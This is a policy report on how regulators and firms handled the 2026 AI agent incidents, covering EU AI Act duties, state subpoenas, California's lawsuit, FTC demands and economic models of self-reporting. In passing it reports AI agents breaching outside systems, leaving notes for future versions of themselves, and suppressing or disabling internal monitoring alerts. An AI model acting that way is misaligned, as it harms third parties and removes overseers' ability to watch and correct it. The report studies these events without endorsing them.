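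OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied, but their answers are not public. In early December a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission was "currently assessing" them. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that Bloomberg also reported the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January. The spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information", although some articles had described the October requests as an investigation.

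### Does the duty cover a model still under test?

The incidents happened while the developers were training or testing their models. Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that, according to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach. Even if the breach was serious enough to report, the Act might not apply to a model that OpenAI had never released.

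The Act's text alone makes a fairly strong case for exempting unreleased models from the reporting duty. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Article 2(8) also excludes such research from the whole Act. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around concepts such as placing something on the market. On this reading, an unreleased model isn't yet a product, so its developer has no duty to report what it does.

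Article 2(8)'s exception for testing in real-world conditions probably doesn't help the Commission, even though OpenAI's models ended up on real servers. The Act defines real-world testing as a way to gather data on how a system performs outside the laboratory, which suggests a deliberate trial, and OpenAI had meant to keep its test inside a sandbox.

The Commission takes a much broader view of the Act. It told Soares that developers' obligations to assess and reduce risks apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large pre-training run, the first stage of training. Article 55 itself requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's development. Recital 115, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, refers to serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model".

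These passages show that legislators had development in mind, but they don't establish that the duty covers unreleased models. A recital can help a court interpret the Act but can't create a duty that its articles exclude. The references to development would also make sense if the duty covered only released models, because companies continue to train and modify models that are already on sale.

Andrš argues more narrowly that companies can't assume the Act exempts a model just because they keep it in-house. Recital 97 gives this some support. It exempts a developer's own model only if the developer uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others, and only if this doesn't affect people's rights. A model that only takes tests would probably meet the first condition, but one that writes much of the code for a commercial product might not.

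*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach but that future incidents may not be reportable. This is plausible because OpenAI ran several models together in the test and seems to have already released at least one of them. If a released model helped carry out the attack, the Act would apply to that model whatever the status of the others. But an unreleased research model could cause the next incident alone, and the regulator might then depend on the developer to report it voluntarily.

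Several facts therefore decide whether a developer has to report an incident in testing:

| Fact | Makes a duty more likely | Makes a duty less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Models involved | At least one was already on the EU market | The developer had released none of them |
| Origin of an unreleased model | It shares a pre-training run with a released model | It comes from a new pre-training run |
| Other uses of the model | It also does work that a commercial product depends on | Researchers only test and study it |
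| Harm | Serious damage, or a breach of people's data protection rights | Unauthorized access with no lasting harm |

The origin of the model matters because the Commission's guidelines treat everything a developer builds from one pre-training run as the same model. Developers often produce research models by training an existing model further, so the guidelines could bring many of these models within the Act. The guidelines don't bind the courts, however, and a developer could avoid this treatment by starting a new pre-training run.

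The type of harm could be decisive for Hugging Face. If the private data the models copied included personal data about people in the EU, the Commission could argue that the breach infringed those people's rights. If it didn't, the Commission would have to rely on serious harm to property or on its own non-binding guidance about cybersecurity. The case looks weaker for RubyGems, because there is less evidence of harm and the agents may all have been running on models still in training.

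The Commission may not need to win this argument about reporting. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which would breach a different part of Article 55. The Commission would then not have to prove that a "serious incident" had occurred, but OpenAI and Anthropic could still object that the Act exempts research. If the Commission fined either company and the company appealed, the EU's courts could decide how far the exemption extends, though this would probably take years.

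## Subpoenas, lawsuits and outside investigators after the 2026 incidents

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission question developers directly. American authorities had no comparable law on AI in 2026, and California had concluded that SB 53 didn't require a report on the Hugging Face breach. State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, used general laws against misleading or endangering the public. In California's investigation under these laws, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, about three times as many incidents as it had made public.

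### Demands that need no reporting rule

Any authority can write to a company and ask what happened, but the company is free to ignore the letter. To compel an answer, American authorities mostly use these demands:

| | FTC study order | FTC civil investigative demand | State attorney general's subpoena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Section 6(b) of the FTC Act | Section 20 of the FTC Act | State law, often a consumer protection statute |
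| Scope | How an industry works, with no suspected violation | A possible violation, such as deceptive or unfair conduct | A possible violation of state law |
| What the company must provide | Mainly written answers and data | Documents, written answers and sworn testimony | Usually the same |
| If the company refuses | The FTC can seek a court order; a small daily penalty may also apply | The FTC must ask a federal court to enforce the demand | The state must usually ask a court to enforce it |
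| Secrecy | The FTC can publish a report, but not trade secrets or confidential commercial information | Answers are exempt from public records requests, but can emerge in a lawsuit | Varies by state; answers often stay confidential unless the state sues |

US enforcement is weaker than the EU's. The European Commission can fine a developer for a misleading answer, while a company that resists a US demand for information usually risks a serious penalty only if it also disobeys a court order. The daily penalty for ignoring a study order is a few hundred dollars, a negligible sum for OpenAI.

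A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw a civil investigative demand. But the FTC normally publishes these requests, so making one may reveal an investigation that would otherwise have stayed secret.

### The FTC's chatbot study

In September 2025 the FTC sent study orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they tested and monitored their chatbots for harm to children and teenagers, before and after release. It also asked how they made money from users' engagement, enforced age limits and used personal information from conversations.

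The FTC didn't need to suspect any of the seven companies of breaking the law, because section 6(b) allows studies without "a specific law enforcement purpose". That makes a study order useful before anything has gone wrong. But most of the FTC's questions concern the companies' procedures, so even complete answers might not show how many children a chatbot had harmed.

As of early December 2026, the FTC has apparently published the questions and the list of recipients but no findings. For an earlier study, it ordered nine social media and video companies to describe their data practices in December 2020 and did not publish its report, *A Look Behind the Screens*, until September 2024. Another study, of partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers, took about a year. Either pace is far too slow for a warning about a model that is escaping its sandbox, though it may be acceptable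 for a study of business practices.

### What the states asked OpenAI

Some states were already investigating OpenAI before the breach. In June 2026, New York's attorney general sent the company a subpoena on behalf of a coalition of states. The Miami Herald's *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* reports that the subpoena covered advertising, health data, the treatment of minors and seniors, and internal policies, among other subjects. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the states, according to the ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*.

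In August, 15 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the breach. They blamed OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness to ensure the safety of its products" (quoted in City & State PA, 2026). They demanded that OpenAI preserve all relevant records, protect employees who reported harmful conduct from retaliation, and stop the kind of testing that had led to the breach until it could show that the testing was safe (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

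The letter didn't oblige OpenAI to answer, but its demand to preserve records had some force, because a court can penalize a company that destroys evidence after such a warning.

Alabama, which had signed the letter, went further. On August 24 the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The text is public, as the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), and contains 16 requests. Several of them go well beyond what any reporting law required of OpenAI:

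- all materials on how and when OpenAI became aware of the intrusion
- all documents on "any other incidents" in which its models gained unauthorized access to a computer, network or account
- a description of the safety measures OpenAI used in the tests
- the name of every employee who had raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing, and the related documents

The request about other incidents applies regardless of how much harm they caused, and OpenAI can't avoid it by deciding that a model wasn't deceptive. OpenAI must also list any document it withholds as legally privileged and supply new material as it finds it. These terms make it harder for OpenAI to omit something without the state noticing, although the state still depends on OpenAI to search its own files honestly.

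Asking for the names of worried employees could lead investigators to the best witnesses, but OpenAI would then have to compile a list of its internal critics.

Alabama knew what to ask largely because of what others had already published. Its subpoena relies on OpenAI's first statement and Hugging Face's technical timeline to define the intrusion, and one request quotes a July 24 Reuters article about notes that agents had apparently left for future versions of themselves. Without these publications, Alabama would have had little reason to send a subpoena.

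Alabama hasn't published OpenAI's answers, so outsiders can't judge whether the company complied. Members of Congress also demanded records from OpenAI, "to little avail," according to Mission Local.

California was slower to use its powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) says the office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law.

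### California's lawsuit

On November 16, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI knew the models it was testing were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and misled the public about its safeguards.

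Bonta did not sue directly under SB 53. His claims rest on two much older and broader areas of law:

- California's **Unfair Competition Law** prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight that it didn't provide.
- **Public nuisance** law covers interference with rights that a community shares. Local governments in California have used it against makers of lead paint. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

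The fraud argument depends on what OpenAI told the public, so it could discourage developers from making detailed promises about their safeguards. A developer that publishes such promises gives an attorney general more statements to test against the facts than one that promises nothing. The nuisance claim doesn't create this incentive, but it is harder to predict how a court will apply it to software tests.

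The figure of more than 80 losses of control also comes from the complaint. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. Some coverage, including Mills's *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (2026), treats all of them as undisclosed, which conflicts with Xinhua's account.

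California says it received little beyond the number of incidents. It says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents. Bonta accuses the company of refusing to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. If so, the state can't distinguish trivial incidents from near-disasters among the 80.

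OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He called the company's response to the breach "extensive and transparent", pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, and said OpenAI would keep sharing information with Bonta's office.

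Other labs have had similar incidents, but that doesn't answer the complaint about the subpoena. OpenAI may have had good reasons to withhold some details, such as unrepaired security flaws in other organizations' systems. It would be harder to justify withholding a basic description of each incident, with the date and the type of system affected. But so far the public has only the state's account of what OpenAI handed over.

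Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and give up any profits from them. He also wants each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, to pay a penalty of $2,500 per violation. The total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted one for each of 80 incidents, each defendant would owe $200,000. But California courts have sometimes counted each person a company misled, so a million misled Californians could expose each defendant to as much as $2.5 billion in penalties.

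The suit may be more valuable as a way to get information. Once a case is under way, the state can demand documents and question employees under oath, and a judge can punish OpenAI for refusing. A settlement could also require regular incident reports, as NHTSA's settlement with Cruise did. But litigation is slow, and courts often let companies keep sensitive documents out of public view.

### The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

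An FTC official confirmed on September 30 that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation began before the OpenAI incident, so the breach can't have prompted it.

The FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14. Curi (2026) reports in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms* that each demand is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC could use the marketing documents to compare what the companies promised with what happened, much as California has tried to do.

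The FTC confirmed the subpoenas but declined further comment, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Much of what is public about their contents comes from an unnamed source.

The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26, the same day Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors (Curi, 2026, *FTC demands Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic had warned in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. According to Curi, the FTC's focus on the company appears to confirm that warning.

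The evidence that Anthropic was singled out is mixed. It was the only company the FTC named as a target of the demands for testimony, and the timing was unhelpful. But an FTC spokesperson said individuals at other AI companies had also received them, and OpenAI received a document demand of similar length. At the state level, OpenAI is the company complaining of being singled out. Companies also have a legal incentive to list every plausible risk in an S-1, so the warning isn't strong evidence of unfair treatment.

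The investigation of METR may have more lasting effects. An evaluator's notes could give the FTC something regulators usually lack, a second source on what happened inside a developer. But if developers expect an evaluator's files to reach the government, they may show evaluators less.

### What OpenAI disclosed on its own

OpenAI's first statement, on July 21, did not say how late it had noticed the hacking. Reuters soon reported the delay, citing its sources, and added that the FBI already knew about the hacking by then, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

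By September 30, OpenAI had also notified 100 outside organizations of what it called "misaligned activity" by its models. Duball quotes the company's criteria in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. OpenAI notified an organization if a model had bypassed the organization's security controls, may have made its online service less available, or had otherwise harmed its website or service.

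These criteria are much broader than SB 53's because they require neither an injury nor a judgment about catastrophic risk. They would be a reasonable starting point for a legal trigger, but they exclude anything that happened entirely inside OpenAI, including the attacks on its own infrastructure that California describes.

The notices probably helped those who most needed to know, since an organization that learns of a break-in can change its passwords and check what the models copied. Everyone else learned very little from them. OpenAI published the number of notices and its criteria, but each recipient learned only about its own case.

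It is also unclear how the 100 notices relate to the 80 incidents. Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026) quotes Bonta telling reporters that the 80 involved "loss of control and access to third-party networks and websites". One incident can affect several organizations, so the two figures could describe the same events. They could also overlap only partly, because OpenAI may have used a different definition for each.

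Later disclosures were frank enough to help the state's case. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta cited this in his complaint six weeks later. He was entitled to do so, but it gave OpenAI's lawyers an obvious argument for publishing less next time.

### The limits of the METR and Redwood inquiry

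OpenAI also let in investigators from METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits. They published their report in late August, about five weeks after OpenAI first disclosed the breach. No government investigation has produced findings that quickly.

At OpenAI's request, they examined only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13 and agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem.

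The dates limited the investigation as much as the excluded questions did. The period under review began a month after OpenAI's first warning sign in May and ended a week before OpenAI connected its models to the attack. The investigators could therefore study what the agents did, but not why OpenAI missed the first warning or took so long to discover the attack.

Encode's Nathan Calvin thought the researchers had done a good job but noted that their report hardly discussed OpenAI's "organizational failures". A narrow inquiry is easier to finish quickly, and a company expecting lawsuits has an understandable reason not to commission findings about its own negligence. But regulators most needed answers to the organizational questions, several of which Alabama asked in its subpoena the same month.

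### The dismissed researchers

OpenAI then dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Duball, one of them had been the company's point of contact with METR and Redwood Research during the reviews of the breach.

OpenAI said the dismissed researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the company's trust. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. The Associated Press reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

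Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to brief an evaluator can still share something the company hasn't approved, and a company can enforce a confidentiality rule more strictly when the information is embarrassing. Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and what the company's procedures allowed.

Evaluators need employees to tell them which logs exist and which questions to ask. Whoever is right about the dismissals, employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs over contact with METR will probably be more careful in future inquiries. The three researchers said in a letter that they feared communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

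### Promises to the White House and access for evaluators

In September the Trump administration and major AI developers agreed on a nonbinding framework that included stronger internal oversight and independent audits. Duball cites reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, circulated an early version of the commitments before the companies met President Trump. He called the result "a start", while OpenAI's Chris Lehane acknowledged the companies would have to make the commitments more specific.

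The following month a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, announced an industry-wide "mandate" for companies to report incidents immediately and fix them. Curi reports that the force was responding to Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems, apparently the visa applications. It isn't clear what law, if any, obliges companies to comply. Without a legal duty, a definition of an incident and a penalty, the mandate is closer to a request than to a law like SB 53.

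Anthropic and OpenAI gave evaluators more access in autumn 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In November OpenAI reached agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mills dates the announcement to November 16, the day California sued. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

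These arrangements are clearly better than an inquiry that starts after the harm has occurred. An evaluator already working inside OpenAI in May might have recognized the importance of models reaching the internet, if its agreed scope had covered the systems involved.

Anthropic's comparison of the METR staff to resident bank examiners is too generous. Bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't remove them, whereas evaluators are there because the developer agreed to let them in. The redaction rights could also become a problem, because it isn't yet clear who would settle a dispute over whether a redaction is narrow enough, and Tesla showed how much a company can withhold as confidential when nobody stops it.

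### How quickly each route worked, and for whom

| Route | What the public learned | Date | Who could learn more |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's statements on the breach | Its models' role, then a fuller account | July 21 and August 26, 2026 | OpenAI |
| Alabama's subpoena | Only the questions | August 24, 2026 | Alabama, if OpenAI answered |
| METR and Redwood inquiry | The agents' conduct over 18 days | Late August 2026 | The investigators |
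| OpenAI's notices | The number of notices and the criteria | September 30, 2026 | 100 organizations, each about its own case |
| FTC demands | Their length and general subjects | October 15, 2026 | The FTC, if the companies answered |
| California's subpoena and lawsuit | More than 80 losses of control | November 16, 2026 | California, though it says it received few details |

OpenAI's own statements were the fastest source, but OpenAI chose what went into them. California took almost four months after the first statement to get its figure, mostly because Bonta waited ten weeks to serve the subpoena. Within another seven weeks, he had the figure and had filed his lawsuit. An earlier subpoena might have revealed the scale of the problem by September.

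The subpoena also revealed that, by California's figures, at most about a third of the known incidents were public. The voluntary routes could not show this, because OpenAI's reports described only the incidents it had chosen to publish, and METR and Redwood had agreed to examine only one period. More than 50 incidents had no public account when the state sued, and California says it doesn't have the details either.

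## How firms respond, and why

OpenAI told California how many incidents it had but, according to the state, very little about them. Companies in other industries have treated regulators in much the same way. This often makes sense given what they could lose by reporting and how likely they are to be caught if they don't, though some firms misread a vague rule or didn't yet know what had happened.

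### The cases compared

The table groups the cases by the firm's main response.

| Response | What the firm did | Power and trigger | Who found the gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing a definition | Honda didn't count police reports it had requested as "notice" of an injury | Standing duty; claim or notice | NHTSA staff noticed a few omissions, Honda's lawyers the rest | $70 million in penalties |
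| | Facebook counted only complaints made on a form that few users could find | Periodic totals; user complaint | Germany's Federal Office of Justice | €2 million fine |
| | Philips judged complaints about foam one at a time | Standing duty; malfunction likely to cause death or serious injury if repeated | FDA inspectors, after the recall | Court order halting US sales of new sleep apnea machines |
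| | OpenAI told the EU about Hugging Face but not RubyGems | Standing duty; serious incident | Independent researchers | Questions from the Commission |
| Letting the clock run | GM put off deciding that its ignition switch was a safety defect | Standing duty; the firm's own decision | NHTSA, after GM reported the defect | $35 million penalty |
| | Tesla filed crash reports months late | Standing duty; notice of a crash | NHTSA | No announced finding |
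| | TikTok took months to replace wrong figures | Information demand; Ofcom's questions | TikTok | £1.875 million fine |
| Reporting little detail | Cruise left out that its car had dragged a woman | Standing duty; notice of a crash | California DMV, through another agency | Lost permits; about $2.1 million in penalties |
| | OpenAI allegedly withheld details of more than 80 losses of control | Information demand; subpoena | California's attorney general | Lawsuit pending |
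| Claiming confidentiality | Tesla redacted nearly all its driver-assistance narratives | Standing duty; notice of a crash | Electrek | Narratives still secret |
| Not looking | Roche left about 80,000 reports unassessed | Standing duty; suspected side effect | British inspectors | EU case closed without a fine |
| | Meta allegedly blocked research on children in virtual reality | None | Current and former employees | Senate hearing; Meta denies it |
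| Contesting the power in court | X argued that a merger had ended Twitter's duty to answer | Information demand; eSafety's questions | eSafety | X lost and paid A$650,000 |
| | xAI sued to block a law on training data | Public disclosure; offering a model to Californians | xAI, which said the law required more than it had published | Lost the first ruling; appeal pending |
| Reporting more than required | OpenAI notified 100 organizations of misconduct by its models | None | No gap | Each learned about its own case |
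| | Anthropic told the government about 20 visa applications | None | No gap | A federal body announced a reporting "mandate" |

Outright refusal is rare. Even X properly answered 17 of the 31 questions it was asked. It is usually safer for a firm to read the definition of a reportable incident narrowly than to refuse, because an event outside the definition carries no reporting deadline or penalty, and the firm can say it acted in good faith. Confidentiality claims harm outsiders more than the regulator, which still gets the data.

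The table can't show how common these responses are, because the news rarely covers firms that report properly and never covers incidents that firms successfully conceal.

### When reporting pays

A firm that knows of an incident gains by reporting it if

*C < q × L*

where *C* is the cost of reporting, *q* is the chance that someone discovers the firm's silence, and *L* is what the firm then loses.

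NHTSA fined Honda about $20,000 for each death or injury claim it omitted, and the maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation. If the penalty were the firm's only loss, it would gain by reporting only if reporting cost less than these amounts:

| | Penalty | 10% chance of discovery | 50% chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, per omitted claim | $20,000 | $2,000 | $10,000 |
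| SB 53, maximum per violation | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |

Honda's incentive to report was even weaker than the table suggests. It paid the legal maximum, so leaving out another thousand claims would have added nothing to the fine. Honda omitted 1,729 claims and reported only 1,114 over the same years, according to the Americus Times-Recorder's *U.S. regulators hit Honda with record fine of $70 million*, so it left out about 61%. Ferrari had earlier paid $3.5 million over lapses that included three deaths, far more per case than Honda paid for under-reporting on a large scale.

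A firm loses more than the penalty if its silence comes to light, because it also bears the lawsuits and lost customers it had hoped to avoid. *L* is then roughly *C + P*, where *P* is the penalty. Substituting this into the formula gives *C < q(C + P)*, so reporting pays if

*C < qP / (1 − q)*

For SB 53, the break-even cost rises to about $111,000 when the chance of discovery, *q*, is 10%, and to $1 million when it is 50%. As *q* approaches 100%, reporting becomes the less expensive choice whatever it costs, because the news will come out anyway.

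This may help explain why AI developers sometimes report more than they have to. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach after Hugging Face had announced the attack and the FBI reportedly knew about it, but journalists, not OpenAI, revealed the company's link to the German website. Two cases are weak evidence of a motive, and OpenAI may simply have considered the second incident trivial.

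SB 53 lowers *C*, the harm a developer expects from reporting, by keeping reports out of public records. It may also raise *q*, the chance that an unreported incident comes to light. Developers must give employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents a yearly notice of their rights (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025), and workers who know their rights are more likely to speak up. But the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small to a developer that fears losing a major customer or disrupting a share sale. Cruise, for example, had far more at stake in its permits than in its fines.

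The formula assumes that somebody at the firm weighs these costs. At Honda, apparently nobody did.

### A smaller penalty for firms that confess

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) showed how an authority could use this calculation. In its basic model, people choose whether to do something harmful. The authority examines each person with probability *p*, and anyone it catches pays a fine *s*. Anyone who confesses pays a smaller fine, *r*. A guilty person will confess if *r* is no more than *p × s*, the average fine they would expect if they stayed silent.

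If the authority sets *r* equal to *p × s*, the harmful act is no more tempting than before, but the authority no longer has to examine firms that confess. Suppose 20 of 100 firms have broken a rule that carries a $1 million fine, and the authority examines 10% of firms. Without confessions, it examines 10. If firms can confess for $100,000, the 20 guilty firms confess and the authority examines only 8 of the other 80. Firms that dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a known amount instead of risking a $1 million fine.

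The result also holds for accidents, such as a chemical leak that a firm tried to prevent. A confession is especially valuable when the authority knows about the harm but not who caused it, because the authority can then stop searching. Hugging Face was in a similar position before OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers.

But the model assumes that firms know what they have done and how likely they are to get caught. The cost of processing reports can also exceed the savings. At a 10% examination rate, handling a report must cost less than a ninth as much as an examination, which could be a problem for a regulator that receives millions of reports.

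A regulator can reduce a fine but not the lawsuits and lost sales that follow a report. SB 53 doesn't fine a developer merely for having an incident, so there is no fine to reduce, but reporting may still expose the developer to those other losses. Kaplow and Shavell thought that authorities in practice often offered too small a discount for self-reporting, even when they had a fair chance of missing the offense.

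### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

Kaplow and Shavell assume that firms already know what they have done, but *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) considers a firm that must first decide whether to test its product.

In one model of product risk disclosure, a firm doesn't know how harmful its product is but can pay to find out. Consumers know the range of possible risks and pay less for products they think are more dangerous. If disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good results and hide bad ones. Consumers become suspicious of firms that publish nothing, but they can't tell whether a firm is hiding bad results or never tested.

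Suppose a product is equally likely to be safe or hazardous. Its maker earns $100 million if consumers know it is safe, $36 million if they know it is hazardous and $64 million if they don't know which it is. Suppose also, for simplicity, that few other firms test, so consumers infer little from a firm's silence. The table gives the maker's profits before the cost of a test, in millions of dollars.

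| | Must disclose | May stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Profit after a good result | 100 | 100 |
| Profit after a bad result | 36 | 64 |
| Average profit with a test | 68 | 82 |
| Profit without a test | 64 | 64 |
| Value of the test to the firm | 4 | 18 |

The firm will run a $10 million test only if it can hide a bad result. If consumers were more suspicious of firms that publish no result, an untested product would earn less than $64 million and the right to publish a good result would be worth even more.

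Polinsky and Shavell show that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure gives consumers all the bad news that firms have, while voluntary disclosure leads firms to test more and therefore produces more good news. A safety regulator mostly needs the bad news, so extra tests that stay secret would help it only if firms fixed the problems they found.

A disclosure duty discourages testing only if firms can choose not to test. Polinsky and Shavell note that this drawback would disappear if the government could perfectly control testing, but its rules cover only some hazards. For example, US rules made bicycle manufacturers test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. The duty also has to be enforceable, because firms would treat disclosure as voluntary if the authority could never establish what they knew.

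Whether a duty to disclose discourages testing also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Consumers in the model then know the firm will compensate them, so they don't worry about the risk, and the duty doesn't affect testing. If firms are liable only when they are negligent, the duty can still discourage testing.

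This exception may not apply well to AI, because in the model, the people harmed are the firm's customers. Hugging Face wasn't buying the AI models that attacked it. Much of a developer's cost of disclosure may come from regulators and others who aren't its customers, and strict liability for customers' losses wouldn't remove that cost.

Firms also tend to have some idea of what a test will find. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) gives the example of a homeowner who suspects there is water under the house. If the owner must disclose a surveyor's findings, they may do best not to hire a surveyor, because buyers will then assume the house is about average. The duty therefore discourages the owners who have the most reason to investigate. Mandatory disclosure still does better than voluntary disclosure in the paper's basic model, because no seller volunteers bad news,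 though voluntary disclosure can do better under other assumptions.

AI developers have commercial reasons to run many tests, including ones that measure what a new model can do, so a reporting duty is unlikely to stop those tests. It is more likely to discourage studies that could produce only bad news, such as the research on children that Meta allegedly blocked.

The absence of a duty to document risks can cause a similar problem. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that developers have a "perverse incentive to intentionally suppress documentation of dangers" unless the law requires documentation and outsiders can examine it. This is compatible with Polinsky and Shavell's result, because a duty to assess and document risks limits the firm's freedom not to look for them. Lawsuits can also discourage investigation after an incident. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026)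 cites evidence from cyber insurance that companies hide forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of their own negligence.

### Tests of the theory

There is little direct evidence on how much disclosure duties reduce testing. US home sellers must disclose lead paint they know about but don't have to check for it. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, says sellers and landlords have "little to no incentive to look". This opinion fits the theory, but it doesn't show that more sellers would test if the law let them hide the results.

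Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency has reduced fines for firms that find, disclose and correct their own environmental violations. A firm that finds a violation through systematic audits can avoid all of the punitive part of the fine, but not the part that recovers what it gained by breaking the rule.

Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared violations disclosed under this policy with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations but only 17% of the others. In one case that the EPA publicized, the telephone company GTE committed 511 violations by failing to notify authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid. The fines that the EPA proposed before any discount also suggested that disclosed violations were less serious.

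Firms therefore seem to confess mostly to minor offenses. But the EPA's policy excludes violations that caused or could cause serious harm, which must explain some of the difference. Firms may also have good reason to fear that confessing to pollution will lead to lawsuits, which the EPA can't waive.

*Corporate self-policing and the environment* compared 551 companies that had used the policy with 551 that had broken environmental law but hadn't used it. It found no evidence that inspections and enforcement led to more disclosure. This fits poorly with the formula, which predicts more reports when the chance of discovery rises. One possible explanation is that both groups were under fairly close scrutiny, since regulators had caught every company in the second group.

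Disclosure can still be evidence that a firm has reformed. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance. An earlier version of the study found strong evidence of less accidental pollution at facilities with clean records, but none at those with worse records. Disclosure by a repeat offender is therefore much weaker evidence of reform.

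### xAI's trade-secret challenge

A firm can also ask a court to block a disclosure rule. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish a summary of the data used to train generative AI models available in the state. The summary must cover at least 12 topics, including where the data came from and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued three days before the law took effect, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)). The next day it published a short summary that it said revealed no secrets. It argued that the law required more, and that this would take its property without compensation, compel it to speak and leave it guessing what to disclose.

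In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but found that xAI had described what AI companies do in general without alleging that its own datasets or data-cleaning methods were distinctive. He also noted that xAI, which argued that the word "dataset" was vague, had used it throughout its complaint.

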